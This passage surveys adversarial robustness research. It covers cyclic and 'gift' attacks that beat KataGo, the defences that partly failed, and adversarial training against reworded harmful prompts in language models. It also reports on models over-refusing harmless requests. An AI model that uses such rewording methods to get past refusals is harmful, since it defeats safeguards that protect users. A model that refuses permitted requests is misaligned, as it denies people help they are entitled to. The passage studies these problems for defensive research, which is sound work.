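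Scaling up would also have to improve robustness to attacks outside the training set, and some evidence suggests that this depends partly on architecture. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), trained modern networks against ℓ∞ attacks only. Such networks usually begin by cutting the image into square patches. Replacing this first stage with a short series of convolutions, which process overlapping areas, made the networks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that they had never trained on. A change in architecture can therefore extend robustness somewhat further than the added training examples would alone. But all three types of attack are limited to small changes in pixel values, and rotations or coloured masks would be a much harder test.

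## The same limits in Go programs and language models

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, so the argument might apply only to images. Go and language models are good further tests because playing Go is a more precisely defined task than image classification, and refusing harmful requests is a less precisely defined one. The rules of Go specify every legal move and determine who has won, but nobody can list all the possible attacks on a language model or define exactly what counts as harmful.

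### Why Go looked easier to defend

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

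In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues expected Go to be unusually favourable to defenders. The best programs are far stronger than any person, and an attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass. Go also has no forced trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial data, because a player that always makes the best move is both as strong as possible and impossible to exploit.

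Self-play resembles adversarial training because the program trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One might therefore expect KataGo to have found and fixed its own weaknesses during training.

### A blind spot for rings of stones

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would look for KataGo's mistakes instead of copying its style.

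The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, but a new attacker trained against that program found a different weakness.

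The new attack is called cyclic because the attacker gets KataGo to build a large connected ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring if it reacted in time, but its network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

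This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, a level well above the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when playing with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

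Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more. As with adversarial images that fool many networks, these results suggest that the programs' weakness has a common cause.

### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. The original attacker's win rate against the defended program fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against that program, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate returned to 92%. The retrained attacker used only a slight variant of its old strategy.

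Win rates depended heavily on how much the defended program searched. The table shows results for KataGo and two other defences that Tseng and colleagues tried. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own account of the work.

| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on known positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
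| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known positions | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on known positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
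| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer-based program | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version had received more than twice as much training on known attacks as the May version, yet a later attacker did better against it. This doesn't show that the defence had become weaker, because the attackers had also trained for longer, but the extra examples had not removed the vulnerability.

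The "gift" attack exploits a different kind of mistake. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently because it evaluates the position as if it could take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The network's input includes which moves this rule bans, but the rule hardly ever matters in normal games, so self-play provides little training in using that information. Training on rings of stones would not be expected to correct this mistake.

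### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker. In each round, KataGo trained until its results stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then retrained the attacker against the improved program. With 256 visits, each defended version quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and continued to beat the attackers from earlier rounds.

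The final program was still vulnerable to attackers trained after it. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits had taken no part in the nine rounds, and it was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. However, it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had beaten undefended KataGo in almost every game at that level. The defence therefore gave some protection against unfamiliar cyclic attacks, especially when the program searched more deeply.

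All the attackers in these rounds captured rings, which differed in size, position and, most of all, the arrangement of the attacker's stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against every version about equally easily, but the network had to learn to defend against them largely one by one.

This is strong evidence for the third premise, that robustness extends mainly to alterations like those added in training. It also shows how hard it is to tell in advance which alterations count as similar, since a person would have expected training on a few rings to protect against all of them.

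Go also complicates the fourth premise, that greater robustness reduces normal performance. Perfect play involves no such trade-off, but KataGo's developer used few attack positions in training to preserve the program's normal strength. Tseng and colleagues used many more and were willing to accept a weaker program on average. A trade-off can therefore arise in training even if the task does not require one.

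The researchers still hope that a larger version of this defence could work. Training KataGo against any fixed attack took little computing power, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Faster ways of generating varied attacks might therefore let training cover enough of the possible attacks. The researchers also suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, which their experiments did not allow.

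### Architecture and self-play

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points first and from distant points only over many layers. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer-based program from scratch on games it played against itself.

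The transformer-based Go program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, by its developers' estimate, and won two of three games against professionals. But with twice as many visits it lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic attacker. At 512 visits it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer. The weakness can therefore arise without the inductive bias of convolutional networks, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

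Architecture can affect how often the weakness appears. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, from openings that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's first defence had looked perfect until somebody retrained the attacker against it.

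After ruling out convolutional networks, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore strange positions. It may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. They did not test this explanation and acknowledge that the cause could also be deep learning more generally.

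Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and was still easy to beat, which suggests that self-play cannot be the whole cause. Large rings under attack are probably rare in games between strong people too. If so, the common factor would be training games that almost never require the correct rule, whether people or programs played them. That would closely match the first premise. The comparison is loose, though, because Ju and colleagues' networks were much smaller than KataGo's and the test games began with the ring already in place.

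### Go programs in 2026

KataGo is still extremely strong in normal play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). He lost the first and won the other two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). The best human player needed a sizeable advantage to win, whereas the researcher who used the cyclic attack on an earlier version could give it a nine-stone head start and still win.

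Players still describe the weakness as unsolved. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing strange, seemingly incompetent moves. His remarks, made on a livestream and reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), are a player's opinion and not a controlled test. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer also includes circular groups among the things that are difficult for Go programs.

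KataGo has since released its own transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers, and the earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume that the networks are robust.

### Refusals that depend on wording

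Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests partly by showing them examples of such requests with refusals. A model may learn to refuse the wordings in its training data but still comply when someone rewords the request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen with natural rewordings that nobody has optimised against a particular model.

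Adversarial training for images aims to make a classifier keep giving the correct label after a small change to the input, whereas adversarial training for refusals aims to stop a language model from ever producing harmful content, whatever the prompt. Refusal training usually alters the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model rather than the words themselves, so the attack can follow a gradient, as PGD does with pixels.

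Hu and colleagues distinguish two errors that can weaken this training. Ideally, training would minimise the average worst-case loss over all naturally occurring harmful prompts and responses, but developers use a fixed set of examples. The first error arises because these examples cover the natural distribution poorly, and the second because the attack used in training fails to find the worst permitted change. Most research has focused on reducing the second error by developing stronger attacks.

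Suppose the training examples resemble 60% of the harmful prompts that a model will receive. If the model fails on 5% of those and half of the others, its overall failure rate is 23%. Training against a perfect attack might eliminate the 5%, but the overall rate would still be 20%. Only training examples that cover more of the harmful prompts can reduce it much further. Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness can require many more examples than accuracy, which makes this harder. Hu and colleagues cite that finding as one reason for the gap.

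### Generating a wider range of prompts

Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training, widens the training set with prompts from a second language model, a diffusion model. It learns prompts and responses together, so it can generate varied prompts that fit a given response. For each of 100 types of harmful behaviour, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective against the model they wanted to protect. They then adversarially trained that model on these prompts, with a penalty for changing its answers in ordinary conversations.

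They also proved a bound on the error that the generator introduces. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss on natural prompts, R_diff the same average on generated prompts, M the largest possible size of the loss, and ε the average total variation distance between natural and generated prompts for the same response. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Then

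$$\left|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}\right|\ \le\ 2M\varepsilon$$

One can pair natural prompts with generated ones so that, on average, the two prompts are identical in all but a fraction ε of the pairs. Identical prompts have the same loss, and the losses in any other pair differ by at most 2M. If M is 1 and ε is 0.05, for example, the average losses on natural and generated prompts differ by at most 0.1.

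The bound explains why a better generator should help, but it gives no numerical guarantee for a real model. Nobody can measure ε without knowing the natural distribution of harmful prompts. The training loss has no fixed maximum because it uses logarithms of probabilities, so M is an assumption. Keeping only the most effective prompts also changes the distribution that the theorem describes.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on two models, using five kinds of attack on 100 harmful behaviours. In the table, the "any attack" column counts a behaviour as broken if at least one of the five attacks succeeded. XSTest measures whether a model helps with harmless requests that look risky, so higher scores are better.

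| Model and training | Success of generated prompts | Success of any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| Llama3-8B, adversarial training on fixed prompts | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| Llama3-8B, training on several kinds of attack | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Llama3-8B, generated prompts without adversarial changes | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| Llama3-8B, distributional adversarial training | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |
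| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 100% | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, adversarial training on fixed prompts | 92% | 93% | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, training on several kinds of attack | 75% | 75% | 0.388 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distributional adversarial training | 14% | 18% | 0.464 |

The Llama results separate the two errors. Adversarial training on fixed prompts stopped an attack that makes random changes to a prompt, but generated prompts still succeeded for 88% of behaviours. Training on generated prompts without adversarial changes did the opposite, with generated prompts succeeding for 23% of behaviours and random changes for 88%. The combined method reduced both rates, to 32% for generated prompts and 0% for random changes. Even training on several kinds of attack, which had helped with images, left most behaviours vulnerable.

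The variety and quality of the training prompts both affected robustness. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated attacks fell from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts produced a model that resisted only 39% of these attacks, compared with 78% for an equally helpful model trained on the most effective prompts.

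The size of the improvement partly reflects the choice of test. The strongest attack also uses prompts from a diffusion model, so models trained with the new method had already seen similar prompts. On Llama, two of the other attacks each succeeded 8% of the time after training with the new method, compared with 4% and 3% after training on several kinds of attack. The results therefore show that training on a wider range of prompts helps against similar prompts, including those about behaviours from a separate test set, but they are weaker evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has yet devised.

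### Refusing harmless requests

The added robustness made both models less helpful. XSTest scores fell from 0.660 to 0.464 for Llama and from 0.748 to 0.464 for Qwen. General knowledge declined much less. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, Llama's score was almost unchanged and Qwen's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. For refusals, the equivalent of losing clean accuracy is mainly refusing requests the model should have helped with.

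A model may refuse to answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because it has learned to refuse requests containing "shoot", a word that also appears in violent requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of this problem to how developers write training examples. A typical response to a harmful request contains a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. They found that the stock refusals lead models to rely on superficial cues, and that training only on the explanations reduced false refusals at a comparable level of safety.

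The link between "shoot" and refusal is a dataset bias, like the link between cows and grass. Kim and Kim's result suggests that developers can avoid part of the trade-off by changing what models learn from the examples, just as robust self-training recovered some clean accuracy for images.

The comparison of 21 models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) is also evidence against a fixed trade-off. The share of harmless requests that models refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and was almost uncorrelated with how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Refusing more often does not guarantee safety, since Airavata, the model that refused the most harmless requests, still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

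But these models differ in their training data and methods, which could hide a trade-off between robustness and helpfulness within each model. Comparisons between different ImageNet networks had the same flaw. Hu and colleagues changed the training of one model at a time and did find a trade-off, though their method made models more robust than older methods did at the same level of helpfulness. Better methods can therefore reduce the loss of helpfulness, but making a given model more robust has so far usually made it less helpful.

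*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most benchmarks for false refusals test each prompt separately. They measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether a small change of wording would reverse its decision. The paper therefore tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent, which is similar to measuring how far an image lies from a decision boundary.

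It is also sometimes unclear whether a refusal is a mistake. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Benchmarks of plainly harmless prompts leave these requests out because they involve breaking rules. Whether a model should help depends on whether the rule deserves to be followed, and no dataset can settle that the way people can agree on whether a photo shows a cat.

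### Whether researchers can measure progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the difficulty of defining and measuring robustness in language models could make another decade of research unproductive. With images, researchers could agree on a perturbation limit and count errors. They have no agreed limit on attacks against language models and no formal definition of a harmful response. They also have to judge whether a defended model remains useful, since a model could avoid harmful responses by refusing every request.

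Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing dangerous. An attack might mislead the judge as well as the model, and a defence that relies on a similar judge may score well only because both judges make the same mistakes. This last objection applies in a mild form to the results of Hu and colleagues, because the same judge helped to select their training prompts and scored the final models.

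Strong attacks are also harder to find automatically for language models than for image classifiers, because words are discrete and can't be changed gradually along a gradient as pixel values can. In 2025, people still found better attacks than automatic methods did. A low success rate in an automatic test may therefore be weak evidence about the worst case, as with PGD when gradients vanish. Companies also update their models without announcing every change, which makes it hard to repeat experiments or compare defences.

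Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that slower progress is natural and worthwhile because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that demonstrating real vulnerabilities is useful, but think that scientific understanding needs narrower problems with precise definitions. Another reply is that refusal is simpler than classification, because some information should never appear in any context. They answer that the same information can take many forms, so a rule that it must never appear is hard to define and even harder to check.

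A more practical reply is that a model does not need to be robust if filters and other safeguards around it make failures rare enough. This is partly convincing, because a company can watch for suspicious use and respond, whereas the Go attackers could query a fixed program as often as they liked. Rando and colleagues accept that these safeguards protect users, but warn that they also make systems harder for outsiders to test.

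Rando and colleagues say that worst-case robustness had barely improved by 2025, though they think defences against average attacks may be improving. Many researchers believe that defences are improving, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The reduction from 77% to 36% on Llama is a substantial gain on a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show how well the model would resist new ones.

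Go programs fail even though the rules define every legal attack and every loss, which suggests that vague definitions are not the main cause of the vulnerability. The rules also allowed Tseng and colleagues to measure exactly how much each defence helped. Rando and colleagues see this as the advantage of studying precisely defined problems.
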